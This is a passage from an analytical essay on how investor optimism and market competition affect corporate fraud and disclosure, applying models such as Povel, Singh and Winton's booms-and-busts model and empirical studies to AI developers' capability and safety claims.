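OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026, and its chief executive's explanation, do not fit a simple reading of these theories. On that reading, a company in its position should list while investors are enthusiastic and assure them that its safety problems are under control. Sam Altman instead told Fortune in September that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also reports him as saying that the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company".

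Taken at face value, this is a company choosing to reduce the pressure Stein describes. It is also unwelcome news for investors, since Altman admitted that important safety work remained undone the same month OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion.

The timing of Altman's safety explanation for delaying the listing makes it less impressive. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the 2027 date had been around for months, with a different explanation each time. In June, reports said that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI was watching SpaceX, whose shares rose after it listed and then quickly tumbled. In August, Friar tied the date to how fast the business grew. Altman gave safety as the third reason, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting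 irresponsibly, when a chief executive had good reason to sound careful.

The three explanations are compatible, and Stan does not say that the last one is untrue. Friar had told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 "or sooner", and Altman then ruled out listing before 2027. But if the company already expected to wait, it gave up little by ruling that out. Talk of models so powerful that society must "contend with" each new level of capability may also impress investors as much as it worries them.

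Postponing the listing still left OpenAI dependent on investors, because it sought money from private ones instead. In October, sources described the new funding round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). The case would count more heavily against the simple prediction if OpenAI had given up a listing it was ready for, at a price it wanted, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). The company was already considering 2027 in June, before anyone there had publicly given safety as the reason for the delay.

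## How investor optimism affects the rate of fraud

The investors in Stein's model can only read a company's results and discount them. Real investors can also investigate by calling customers, trying the product or paying an engineer to read the code. This takes time and money, so they do it only when they are doubtful enough, and a manager who is thinking of lying has to guess whether they will.

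*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models how investor optimism affects the rate of fraud. In the model, fraud is rare when investors are gloomy, because they won't invest in any company without checking it first. It is also rare when they are euphoric, because a bad company can get money without lying. Fraud peaks in between, when times are good but not exceptional. Fraud here means deliberately misstating results, in the accounts or in a news release, so sincere over-optimism doesn't count.

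### The investor's three choices

Every manager in the model runs one firm and needs money for one project. A good firm's project makes money on average, and a bad firm's loses money. Managers know which kind of firm they run, but investors know only what share of the firms asking for money are good.

Each investor meets one manager and sees a free signal about the firm, either high or low. For Larkfield, "96 percent" would be a high signal. Good firms are more likely to send a high signal, but bad firms sometimes send one by chance. The manager of a bad firm can also commit fraud, which makes a high signal more likely but not certain. Fraud takes effort and carries a risk of punishment. Managers want the money even for a bad project because they enjoy running a funded firm whether or not the project succeeds.

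In an invented example, a project costs 100 and pays 200 if it succeeds. Getting the funding is worth 10 to the manager, and fraud costs 1.

| | Good firm | Bad firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Investor's average gain or loss | +60 | −40 |
| Chance of a high signal without fraud | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a high signal with fraud | – | 0.6 |

After seeing the signal, the investor believes that the firm is good with probability *q*, and has three choices:

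- walk away, which earns nothing;
- check the firm at a cost of 8 and invest only if it is good, which earns 60*q* − 8 on average;
- invest without checking, which earns 60*q* − 40(1 − *q*) on average.

Economists call the check monitoring, and in the model it always reveals the truth. The investor does better by checking than by walking away once *q* passes 8/60, or about 0.13, and better still by investing without a check once *q* passes 0.8. When *q* is 0.8, one such firm in five is bad, so a check saves the investor an average of 8 (a fifth of 40), which is what the check costs.

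Managers of bad firms care only about the upper threshold. They can't pass a check, so they need an investor who doesn't check, and fraud benefits them only if it improves their chances of finding such an investor.

### When fraud pays

Let *s* be the share of firms that investors believe are good. Let *h* be the chance that a bad firm sends a high signal, which is 0.3 if all bad firms are honest and 0.6 if they all commit fraud. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, an investor who sees a high signal concludes that

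*q* = 0.8*s* / (0.8*s* + *h*(1 − *s*))

Investors will trust a high signal if *q* is at least 0.8. This requires *s* to be at least 0.60 if every bad firm is honest, and at least 0.75 if every bad firm commits fraud. For a low signal, 0.2 replaces 0.8 in the formula and 1 − *h* replaces *h*. Investors will then back a firm despite its low signal if *s* is at least 0.889 when every bad firm commits fraud, or at least 0.933 when none does. These four values of *s* separate what Povel and colleagues call five regimes.

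| Regime | Believed share of good firms | After a high signal, investors | After a low signal, investors | Bad firms that commit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Trust | below 0.60 | check or walk away | check or walk away | none |
| Skeptical | 0.60 to 0.75 | check two times in three | always check | rises from none to all |
| Trust-Signals | 0.75 to 0.889 | invest unchecked | always check | all |
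| Optimistic | 0.889 to 0.933 | invest unchecked | check one time in three | falls from all to none |
| Fund-Everything | above 0.933 | invest unchecked | invest unchecked | none |

Fraud is most tempting in the Trust-Signals regime, where investors fund every firm with a high signal and check every firm with a low one. Fraud raises the chance of a high signal by 0.3, so a manager who values funding at 10 gains 3 from it on average. Because fraud costs the manager only 1, every bad firm commits it.

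In the Skeptical regime, neither bad firms nor investors can settle on a fixed rule. If every bad firm lied, investors would check all high signals and lying would be pointless, but if none lied, investors would stop checking and lying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, investors trust one high signal in three, which reduces the value of fraud from 3 to 1, equal to its cost. At a belief of 0.65, about 24 percent of bad firms commit fraud.

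The Optimistic regime is similar, except that investors doubt only low signals. They let two in three of those pass without a check, so a bad firm gains little by lying to avoid one. Above 0.933, investors assume that a firm with poor results is probably a good one that had bad luck, so a bad firm has no reason to lie.

The average firm in this example is worth backing whenever *s* is above 0.4, so all the fraud happens in good times. This is because investors can check firms. If a check cost more than 24, nobody would pay for one, and investors would back any firm whose *q* was above 0.4. Fraud would then begin at a belief of 0.20 and end at 0.70, a range that includes many mediocre times. When checks are affordable, investors stay cautious until they are much more optimistic, and lying becomes profitable only after that.

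### Cheaper checks can increase fraud

One would expect cheaper checks to reduce fraud. If the cost of a check halves from 8 to 4, investors then need to be 90 percent sure of a firm before they skip the check, and all four boundaries move up.

| | Check costs 8 | Check costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud begins | 0.60 | 0.771 |
| Every bad firm commits fraud from | 0.75 | 0.871 |
| Some bad firms stop from | 0.889 | 0.947 |
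| Fraud ends | 0.933 | 0.969 |
| Bad firms committing fraud at a belief of 0.65 | 24% | none |
| Bad firms committing fraud at a belief of 0.95 | none | 93% |

The cheaper check works as expected when investors' belief is 0.65, but at 0.95 it makes bad firms start lying. Investors who used to fund every firm now find it worthwhile to investigate those with low signals, so a bad firm has a reason to look better than it is. Investors in the model are looking for good projects rather than for fraud as such, so they focus on the firms that look worst.

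At that level of investor optimism, only one firm in 20 is bad, so the 93 percent of bad firms that lie make up fewer than 5 percent of all firms. As a share of all firms, fraud peaks at 25 percent when a check costs 8 and at 13 percent when it costs 4. In this example, cheaper checks do more good than harm overall, although they could increase fraud in an industry that investors are already optimistic about.

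### Why more trusted disclosure can backfire

Suppose a new rule requires companies to publish fuller accounts, so that an honest bad firm sends a high signal by luck only 20 percent of the time instead of 30. Fraud still raises that chance by 30 percentage points. At a belief of 0.65, the share of bad firms that commit fraud rises from 24 percent to 57 percent, because investors have more reason to trust a high signal and bad firms therefore have more to gain from faking one.

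In this case the extra fraud cancels the whole benefit of the rule. About 37 percent of bad firms send a high signal both before and after the rule, because investors are indifferent between trusting and checking at that proportion. The range of beliefs in which some firms lie also widens, from between 0.60 and 0.933 to between 0.50 and 0.941. The rule helps at a belief of 0.8, where every bad firm was already lying, and the share of bad firms that send a high signal falls from 60 percent to 50 percent.

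Povel and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules must make fraud itself harder, and that a small change may not be enough. When investors' belief is 0.65, doubling the cost of fraud from 1 to 2 has no effect on how many firms lie, because investors respond by checking only one in three high signals instead of two in three. Fraud stops altogether only when its cost passes 3, the most it can be worth to a manager.

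They applied this reasoning to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the law that tightened American corporate reporting after Enron, and warned that investors might rely on the improved accounts and check less. That warning seems too pessimistic about disclosure in general. Detailed reports are usually harder to fake than vague ones, because an auditor or a rival can compare one figure with another. If Larkfield had to publish the contracts it used to test Docket along with the 96 percent figure, anyone could rerun the test. Their result applies best to disclosures that look more reliable but are no easier to check.

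### Why fraud surfaces after a boom

In practice, investors find out the true share of good firms late, though the analysis so far has assumed they know it. Suppose the share is 95 percent in a boom and 50 percent in a slump, and investors think there is an 80 percent chance that the boom is still on. They then expect 86 percent of firms to be good, which puts them in the Trust-Signals regime, so every bad firm commits fraud.

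Investors therefore expect 14 percent of firms to be lying. The actual share is 5 percent if the boom is still on and 50 percent if it has ended. In the second case, 43 percent of the firms that investors funded without checking turn out to be bad, compared with the 11 percent they expected. If investors had known for certain which state they were in, there would have been no fraud, because 0.95 falls in the Fund-Everything regime and 0.50 in the No-Trust regime.

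Povel and colleagues argue that trusting published figures may have been sensible given what investors knew, although people tend to blame investors for carelessness after a wave of scandals. Firms that commit fraud are also surprised when the boom turns out to have ended, because each knows only that it is in trouble itself. Fraud delays this discovery, since bad firms that report good results make the boom appear to continue. Honest rivals may feel pressure to match those results, as competitors of the telecommunications company WorldCom did in the 1990s.

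Regulators may add to the pattern if they investigate more after a crash, because they will then find more old frauds, whenever those began. Sun, Tam and Young (2020), in *The Stock Market Response to a "Regulatory Sine Curve"*, counted articles about financial regulation in three American newspapers back to 1900. Coverage rose in recessions and faded as the economy recovered, and after 1985 its correlation with economic growth was −0.57. Newspaper coverage is a rough measure of what regulators do, though, and reporters may write about regulation because a scandal has just broken. Fang, Li and Wang suggest that regulation can also contribute to waves of fraud by leading companies to commit fraud at the same time.

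A count of fraud cases by the year they became public is a poor guide to when companies were lying most, so a low count during a boom doesn't mean that few companies were lying then.

### Evidence from companies that went public

In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) tested the model, which Winton had helped build, on American companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Researchers can only count the frauds that someone caught, so a rise in cases could mean more fraud or better detection. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used two linked equations, one for the chance that a company commits fraud and one for the chance that someone detects it.

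As predicted, they found that companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. They traced this to how closely investors monitored companies and how much executives' pay depended on short-term results, both of which varied with optimism. The second cause is closer to Stein's account than to the model of Povel and colleagues, in which managers' pay plays no part.

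An earlier draft, from 2008, contains a more specific test, using companies that listed between 1995 and 2002. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and usually know them well, so they can probably check them more cheaply than other investors can. Wang and colleagues found that companies with venture backing were less likely to commit fraud when investors expected little of the industry, and more likely when they expected a lot. Halving the cost of a check had the same two effects in the worked example. Underwriters, the banks that manage a share sale, instead seemed to care about preventing fraud itself, to protect their reputations.

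Povel and colleagues also point to the late 1990s, when investors liked telecommunications companies but were even more enthusiastic about internet companies. Few internet companies were accused of fraud, but the telecommunications companies WorldCom, Qwest, Global Crossing, Nortel and Lucent all were. In the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013), Winton explains that many internet companies went public with no revenue, so they did not need to falsify their accounts.

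The comparison is suggestive, but the pattern could also arise because companies with no revenue have none to inflate. The economists also knew about these scandals when they built the model, so the scandals can illustrate it but not test it.

In *Predicting Accounting Misconduct*, Hegde and Zhou (2018) looked at optimism about individual companies instead of industries. They studied American companies that deliberately misstated their accounts between 1996 and 2012 and later corrected them. One of their measures of optimism was Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The likelihood of misreporting rose with Q until Q reached 2.4, above the average of 1.97, and then fell. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's own Q raised the likelihood by 1.04 percent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in its industry's Q raised it by 0.65 percent.

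These effects are small, which suggests that optimism is a useful warning sign for a regulator screening thousands of companies but a poor reason to suspect any particular one. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since false accounts can make investors optimistic. Hegde and Zhou ran several tests for this and still found the hump-shaped relationship between optimism and fraud.

### Evidence from start-ups

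Most AI companies are private, and *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on private companies. The researchers searched court records and regulators' files for fraud cases against venture-backed American start-ups founded since 2000. Among about 105,000 companies, they found 550 cases that ended in a penalty, a settlement or another outcome other than dismissal. They then examined the companies' characteristics before the fraud began.

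Start-ups that first raised money in a hot market were more likely to commit fraud later. When average valuations in a start-up's industry were one standard deviation higher in the year it first raised money, the later fraud rate was 18 to 24 percent higher (the paper gives both figures). The paper still found this link after controlling for the start-up's own valuation, which suggests that investors in a hot market screen all start-ups less carefully.

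In a February 2026 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues also report that companies whose founders controlled the board were 88 percent more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control. The founders' age, education and experience made little difference.

The research also suggests that founders suffer less for fraud than one might expect. Over the six years after the charges, accused founders started about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who weren't accused. Some do go to prison, and Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos was sentenced to more than 11 years. But if investors will usually back a founder again, founders in the model have little to lose from fraud, and a modest fine won't change many decisions.

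The study does not confirm the prediction that fraud declines when investors are most optimistic. Among start-ups valued at $500 million or more in their first venture round, 7.2 percent had a fraud case, compared with 1.9 percent of those valued between $100 million and $500 million. If the prediction were right, one might expect the more highly valued group to have the lower rate. However, lawyers and regulators pay more attention to large companies, which could account for some of the gap.

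### Does the model fit the AI boom?

Parts of the model describe AI investment in 2025 and 2026 well. Companies send free signals all the time, including benchmark scores, demonstrations and revenue figures. Nisli, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that the AI label has become a way of setting prices, and that start-ups get higher valuations the more they exaggerate. If so, investors are rewarding a signal without checking it, the condition under which fraud is profitable.

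It is harder to say which regime the industry is in, because nobody can observe the boundaries. The investors who made OpenAI lower its asking price in the autumn of 2026 were clearly not funding everything, but a start-up seeking its first few million dollars may face much less resistance. The model would fit a year with many AI frauds (good times) or few (exceptional times), so it forecasts poorly unless someone measures optimism separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

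Evidence on how carefully investors check AI companies is limited and mixed. Ivezic (2026), in *Why Venture Due Diligence Got Worse for Deep Tech*, argues that deals for frontier technology now close before anyone can check the science. Ivezic writes mainly about quantum computing, where claims are much harder to test than claims about a contract-reading program. But the same pressure exists wherever investors compete for a deal, because an investor who asks for three weeks of tests, even inexpensive ones, may lose the deal to one who doesn't.

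Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a tool that uses ten AI agents to verify founders' claims and reduces hours of work to ten minutes. A partner at the investment firm SMRK built the tool, so the ten-minute figure is itself a capability claim by someone with a product to promote. If such tools do work, the example of the halved cost applies. They should reduce fraud where investors are wary, but could encourage it in the most fashionable parts of the industry, where weak companies now get money without having to pretend to be strong.

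Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, reports that investors have started to screen founders by how they use AI in their emails and pitch decks. Founders can now produce a polished pitch with almost no effort, so polish is weaker evidence that a company is any good. In the model, this has a benefit because investors check more when they trust the free signal less, which makes faking the signal less worthwhile.

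Other assumptions in the model fit AI companies poorly. Each firm in the model has a single investor, who pays for the check and gets the whole benefit. Large AI companies have dozens of investors, and each may hope that another has done the check. Dyck and colleagues found that one additional investor was associated with a fraud rate about 9 percent higher. The model also assumes that managers know for certain whether their firm is bad. The founders of an AI company often can't tell whether their next AI model will work, and if they are sincere but wrong, investors lose the same money even though no one committed fraud.

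The size of the potential return also matters. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to return many times the investment. If success in the worked example paid 300 instead of 200, a bad firm would lose its investor only 10 on average. Fraud would then end at a belief of 0.467, because above that level investors would back every firm without checking. Investors who hope for enormous returns from AI may be rational to check very little, but customers who rely on a product that doesn't work get no share of those returns.

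The model is least convincing in the Fund-Everything regime. Funding there is all or nothing, so a firm that is sure of getting it has no reason to lie. A real start-up in that position can still lie to raise more money at a higher valuation. Povel and colleagues cite Bebchuk and Bar-Gill (2002), in which firms commit fraud for this reason. This motive would help explain why the most highly valued start-ups in the data have the most fraud cases, and it means that investors' extreme enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee that start-ups will be honest.

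Like Stein's argument, this one applies better to capability claims than to safety claims. An investor may pay to find out whether Docket leaks customers' files, because a leak could lead to lawsuits or lost sales, but has little financial reason to pay to find out whether it harms strangers. The theory also assumes a perfect check, which doesn't exist yet for many safety claims.

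## Whether competition makes companies more or less honest

In the theories of Stein and of Povel and colleagues, managers worry about investors and hardly at all about other companies. But Larkfield also has rivals, which give it reasons both to lie and to tell the truth. If a rival inflates its accuracy figures, Larkfield loses customers by publishing its true ones. But customers who catch Larkfield lying can switch to that rival, and an analyst who compares the two products may notice that one figure looks wrong. Economists disagree about which effect is stronger, and there is evidence for both.

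### How rivalry makes honesty expensive

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that people who blame bad conduct on greed often overlook competition. His examples include child labor, corruption and companies that manipulate their earnings. When bad conduct cuts costs, competition pushes prices down, so honest owners earn less and become less willing to pay for good conduct.

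Suppose an honest competitor of Larkfield charges $100 to review a contract. The work costs $80, and testing the software for privacy leaks costs another $5, so the company makes $15. It would make $20 without the tests, but its owners are happy to give up the extra $5. Then new companies that skip the tests push the price down to $84. The honest company now loses $1 on every contract if it keeps testing and makes $4 if it stops, so its owners can no longer afford the tests, even though their values haven't changed.

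A false claim can save a company money, because claiming 96 percent accuracy is much cheaper than building software that accurate. Inflated earnings also help a company raise money, which puts honest rivals at a disadvantage when they need money too. *Financial Fraud and Investor Awareness* (Gui, Huang and Zhao, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about financial products. In its model, new firms discourage honesty by making honest products less profitable, although an honest firm can sometimes win customers from a dishonest one by warning them about fraud.

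Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. This effect could take a generation, though, and it helps only if customers can tell which companies behave well.

### How information about rivals affects fraud

*Industry informational interactions and corporate fraud* (Wang and Winton, 2021) examines three ways competition can affect a company's incentive to mislead investors. All three concern what companies reveal about themselves and who pays attention.

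Competition affects honesty partly through how strongly the product market reacts to a single company's news. Suppose Larkfield is one of three companies selling contract-reading software, and it falsely reports that its sales have doubled. Investors are pleased, but the other two companies conclude that demand is booming and hire more salespeople, so Larkfield faces tougher competition. In an industry of 300 small companies, nobody would change their plans because of one report, so lying would do Larkfield less harm. Wang and Winton found more fraud where the product market was less sensitive to individual companies' information.

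Competition can also affect honesty through relative performance evaluation, which means judging managers by how their company does compared with its rivals. Wang and Winton found that this practice encourages fraud, although boards have a good reason to use it, since it avoids rewarding managers for a boom that lifted everyone.

The simplified model of Larkfield's managers, who inflated their results by 0.3 to raise the share price, shows why competition might make companies less honest. If the managers also gain 0.2 for each unit by which their report beats the average rival's, their best amount of inflation rises to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Rivals in the same position do the same, so no company gains an advantage, but each company's loss from inflating rises from 0.045 to 0.125. A company that stays honest while investors expect inflation loses even more, 0.25, because its share price falls and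 it appears to be doing worse than its rivals.

Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015), in *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud*, found that fraud was more likely in companies with a large pay gap between the chief executive and the executives competing for that job. Those executives compete with colleagues rather than with other companies, so this is only indirect evidence about market competition.

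Competition also affects honesty through how much information outsiders collect about each company. If investors and analysts find it worthwhile to study only the industry as a whole, they are less likely to notice a false report from one company. Wang and Winton found that fraud in such industries was more likely to occur and less likely to be detected.

Their results also suggest that fraud can make booms and busts worse in industries with many companies and no dominant ones. According to *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments* (Beatty, Liao and Yu, 2011), a 2010 draft of the same research found that fraud in competitive industries rose sharply during investment booms and peaked a year after the boom did, while fraud in concentrated industries stayed about constant. The draft's company-level results were weaker. Booms were generally associated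 with less fraud, and in competitive industries this link disappeared.

### How rivals help to keep a company honest

Outsiders can compare a company's results with those of its close rivals. Managers can alter their own past figures to make this year's look plausible, but they can't alter their rivals' figures. If a company's sales double while those of every similar company are flat, an auditor has an obvious reason to ask why. The American Accounting Association summarizes a study in which companies that committed fraud had revenue growth averaging 17.2 percent above that of their industry peers, compared with 4.8 percent for other companies.

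In *Product Similarity, Benchmarking, and Corporate Fraud*, Boone, Grieser and colleagues (2024) tested whether such comparisons deter fraud. They studied 83,412 company-years (one company in one year) of American public companies between 1996 and 2014. They scored how similar two companies were, from 0 to 1, by comparing the words each used to describe its business in annual reports. Nike scored 0.096 with Under Armour and 0.017 with Lululemon. They counted a company-year as fraudulent if it later led to a regulator's enforcement action or a shareholder lawsuit over misleading accounts. By this definition, 2.66 percent of company-years were fraudulent.

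Companies whose products were one standard deviation more similar to their rivals' had an 11 to 22 percent lower rate of fraud the following year, depending on the method. In one typical estimate, the rate was about 2.2 percent of company-years instead of about 2.7 percent. The link was strong among complex companies, whose accounts are hard to judge on their own, and inconsistent among simple ones. This fits the explanation that comparing companies gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

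These data also include only detected fraud, but here that limit probably strengthens the evidence for the theory. Having similar rivals should make a company's fraud easier to detect, so if companies lied just as often, those with similar rivals would have more known cases. Boone and colleagues found fewer, so these companies probably did lie less. A model that estimated fraud and detection separately produced the same result.

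Customers and staff can also punish a company by leaving, which is easier when it has competitors. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, studied 64,173 company-years from 8,427 American companies between 2000 and 2018. They measured competition by "fluidity", which is high when the words a company uses to describe its products match the changes its rivals are making to their own descriptions. In effect, it measures whether rivals are moving into the company's market. The outcomes they studied were violations of federal rules and the resulting penalties.

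A one-standard-deviation rise in fluidity was associated with penalties about 28 percent lower. The paper gives 31.5 percent because it multiplies the effect of one unit instead of compounding it. Both figures are rough because about 88 percent of the company-years had no violation. Chen and colleagues also looked at 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. In the three years after a cut, penalties fell by just under a fifth relative to companies in other industries.

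Chen and colleagues found that violations did more damage to companies in competitive markets. Sales growth slowed more, investors demanded higher returns, and staff were more likely to leave after violations that affected employees. They also cite research showing that companies under intense competition are more likely to publicize a rival's wrongdoing, so a company that hides wrongdoing risks being exposed by competitors as well as regulators.

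### Why the studies disagree

In *Competition, Cost Analytics, and Offsetting Strategies*, a doctoral dissertation on accounting fraud, Du Pon (2021) found that companies were more likely to commit fraud in industries where customers could easily substitute one product for another, where new companies could easily enter, or where there were many competitors. This contrasts with Boone and Chen, whose work might suggest that competition makes companies honest.

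| Study | Measure of competition | Outcome | Difference when the measure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | Similarity to rivals' products | Financial fraud | 11 to 22 percent lower |
| Boone and colleagues | Fluidity | Financial fraud | No significant link |
| Chen and colleagues | Fluidity | Penalties for breaking federal rules | About 28 percent lower |
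| Du Pon | Ease of substitution | Financial fraud | 44 percent higher |
| Du Pon | Threat of new entrants | Financial fraud | 34 percent higher |
| Du Pon | Number of competitors | Financial fraud | 23 percent higher |

Fluidity was associated with lower penalties but had no significant link to financial fraud. Boone and colleagues controlled for product similarity when they tested fluidity's link to fraud, which may have left little for fluidity to explain. But large tariff cuts were also associated with fewer penalties in one study and no significant change in fraud in the other.

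The most likely reason is that the two outcomes have little in common. Nearly 95 percent of the violations in Chen and colleagues' data concerned customers, employees or the environment, and workplace safety alone accounted for about 40 percent. A factory that ignores safety rules hasn't necessarily told investors anything false. The study is therefore weak evidence that competition makes companies truthful, though it is good evidence that competition discourages some kinds of harm.

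The difference between Boone and Du Pon is harder to explain, because "similar" and "substitutable" sound like the same thing. Du Pon's measure reflects price competition across a whole industry, while Boone and colleagues mostly compared companies within the same industry and year. Both could be right if fierce price competition pushes a whole industry toward fraud, but the companies in it with the closest rivals lie less because outsiders can check their figures more easily.

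Du Pon also found that the link between substitution and fraud was much stronger in industries that used outdated costing methods. In those industries, a one-standard-deviation rise in substitution was associated with 97 percent more fraud, compared with 35 percent elsewhere. One possible reason is that managers who misjudge their costs set bad prices, get worse results than they expected and then try to hide them.

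Other research is just as divided. Man, Yi and Cheng (2013) found that American manufacturers facing more competition between 1996 and 2005 reported higher-quality earnings. But *Product Market Threats and Stock Crash Risk* found that companies under competitive threat were more prone to sudden falls in their share price, and attributed this to managers withholding bad news until they no longer could. Competition could therefore lead a company to break fewer rules but also to disclose less bad news.

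In a related theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2023), the kinds of misconduct that survive depend on whether a market has a few large companies or many small ones. It is probably better to ask whether outsiders can compare companies' claims and act on what they learn than whether competition in general makes companies honest.

### How one company's fraud misleads its rivals

Comparing a company with its rivals helps expose false claims only if the rivals are honest. A paper excerpted by Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment website, models two companies whose fortunes are linked. Investors judge company A partly by company B's report. If B manipulates its report, investors learn less from it about A, so A's managers fear exposure less and manipulate their own report more. The manipulation spreads even though investors in the model are rational and expect it.

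Companies also use their rivals' reports to decide what to build. Beatty and colleagues studied 35 accounting frauds by Fortune 500 companies, each in a different industry, and 2,305 rivals of those companies. In the first and second years after a fraud began, the rivals spent about 20 percent more than before on things such as buildings and equipment, while spending by companies in related industries did not change significantly.

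The timing suggests that the fraud caused rivals to invest more, rather than the reverse. Rivals did not increase their investment in the year before the fraud or the year it began, and their spending returned to its earlier level after the fraud ended. Rivals also increased their investment more when the overstatements were larger. The difference between the third of frauds with the largest overstatements and the third with the smallest was about 32 percent of rivals' earlier investment.

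These investments turned out badly and were more weakly linked to later cash flows for at least three years. Rivals' executives seem to have been fooled, because they bought more shares in their own companies during the fraud. The effect appeared mainly where the same analysts covered both the fraudulent company and its rivals. Analysts also rated the rivals' shares more favorably in those years, so the people investors might expect to catch a false report were apparently helping to spread its message.

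WorldCom, the best-known case, overstated its earnings by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002 and exaggerated the growth of internet traffic. AT&T's former vice chairman, Charles Noski, recalled that his company kept dissecting WorldCom's public figures and "would scratch our heads" over how it did so well. Other carriers invested $90 billion, and much of the new fiber-optic network ended up running at only about 3 percent of capacity. One consulting firm blamed WorldCom's faulty projections for a substantial part of the waste.

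Yearly investment in telecommunications networks more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, but WorldCom's accounting fraud began only in 1999, so much of the boom must have had other causes.

A fraudulent company may also distort its market by acting as if its false figures were true. In *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*, Sadka (2006) used WorldCom to show that a company pretending to be unusually efficient has to cut prices or win market share, because investors would otherwise become suspicious. Honest rivals then face prices that no company could sustain. Kedia and Philippon (2005), in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, similarly argue that bad managers hire and invest too much to look like good ones.

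Misconduct can spread without competition for customers. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2014), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found that companies were more likely to commit financial misconduct if neighboring companies did, especially if the companies were of similar size or their chief executives were of similar age. Local waves of misconduct also coincided with political fraud, which suggests that people partly copy what those around them seem to get away with.

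### What this suggests about AI developers

None of these researchers studied frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. There are few frontier developers, outsiders watch them closely, and many people run their models on the same tests. By Wang and Winton's reasoning, close attention and rivals who react quickly should discourage false claims. But constant ranking should encourage false claims, because a small lead on a well-known test can impress investors, customers and potential staff.

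Competition is probably a fairly strong check on claims about what released products can do. If a developer claims that its model writes much better code than a rival's, programmers can give both models the same tasks and switch if the claim is false. The rival also has the skill and the commercial incentive to expose a false claim. However, developers can tune a model to do well on a particular test, so even a shared benchmark may mislead.

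Competition does less to keep capability claims honest when outsiders cannot compare them, as with claims about unreleased models. Private developers' finances are also harder to compare than the public accounts that Boone and colleagues used.

Safety claims get much less of this discipline, because developers have no common yardstick for how likely a model is to cause serious harm. If two developers both say they tested their models thoroughly for dangerous uses, customers have little basis for ranking them, so a customer who wanted to leave the less careful company might not know which one it was.

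Shleifer's argument is more worrying when applied to safety. Testing takes time and money, and a company that delays a release to do more of it may lose customers who can't see the benefit. Competition may therefore lead to false safety claims indirectly. A developer could describe its testing accurately one year, then cut back the testing the next year to keep up with a rival without updating the description.

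Chen and colleagues' results on environmental violations offer a rough comparison, because pollution often harms people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Share prices did not fall significantly after those violations became public, even in competitive markets. Sales growth did slow, however, and competition was associated with fewer environmental violations. But a regulator had caught those companies breaking a rule, whereas much AI safety work is still voluntary, and competition was not associated with doing more for employees, customers or communities than the law required.

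False claims about capability or safety could also mislead other developers. An inflated capability claim might persuade rivals to buy more computing power or release a model early, much as WorldCom's figures encouraged others to lay cable. An inflated safety claim might persuade them that a powerful model needs less testing than it does. Rivals can check the capability claim by trying the model once it is public, but they have no comparable way to check the safety claim. If serious failures are rare, a developer that tests less as a result may see nothing go wrong for years.

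## When companies stay silent about bad results

A company can leave out a bad test result instead of lying about it, as Larkfield's website leaves out the time Docket mixed up two customers' files. Rivals then have no false figure to disprove, and courts tend to treat a pure omission more leniently than a lie. Yet two economists argued in 1981 that silence shouldn't work either, because buyers will take it as a bad sign, so every company except the worst will prefer to publish. This argument, which economists call unraveling, holds only under certain conditions, and AI developers often don't meet them.

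### Why buyers should distrust silence

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined someone selling boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and buyers know this. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them.

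Now suppose that many companies sell programs like Docket. Each has run a safety test, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no company publishes its score, buyers expect 50 from each, so those that scored above 50 gain by publishing. The silent companies then average 25, so those that scored between 25 and 50 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This can't settle at any cut-off above zero, because the companies below the cut-off average half of it, and one just below it would gain by publishing.

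The argument rests on five premises:

1. Whatever a company publishes is true, because buyers can check it later at no cost.
2. Publishing costs nothing.
3. Buyers know that the company has a result.
4. Buyers notice a missing result and draw the right conclusion.
5. The company cares only about what buyers will pay now.

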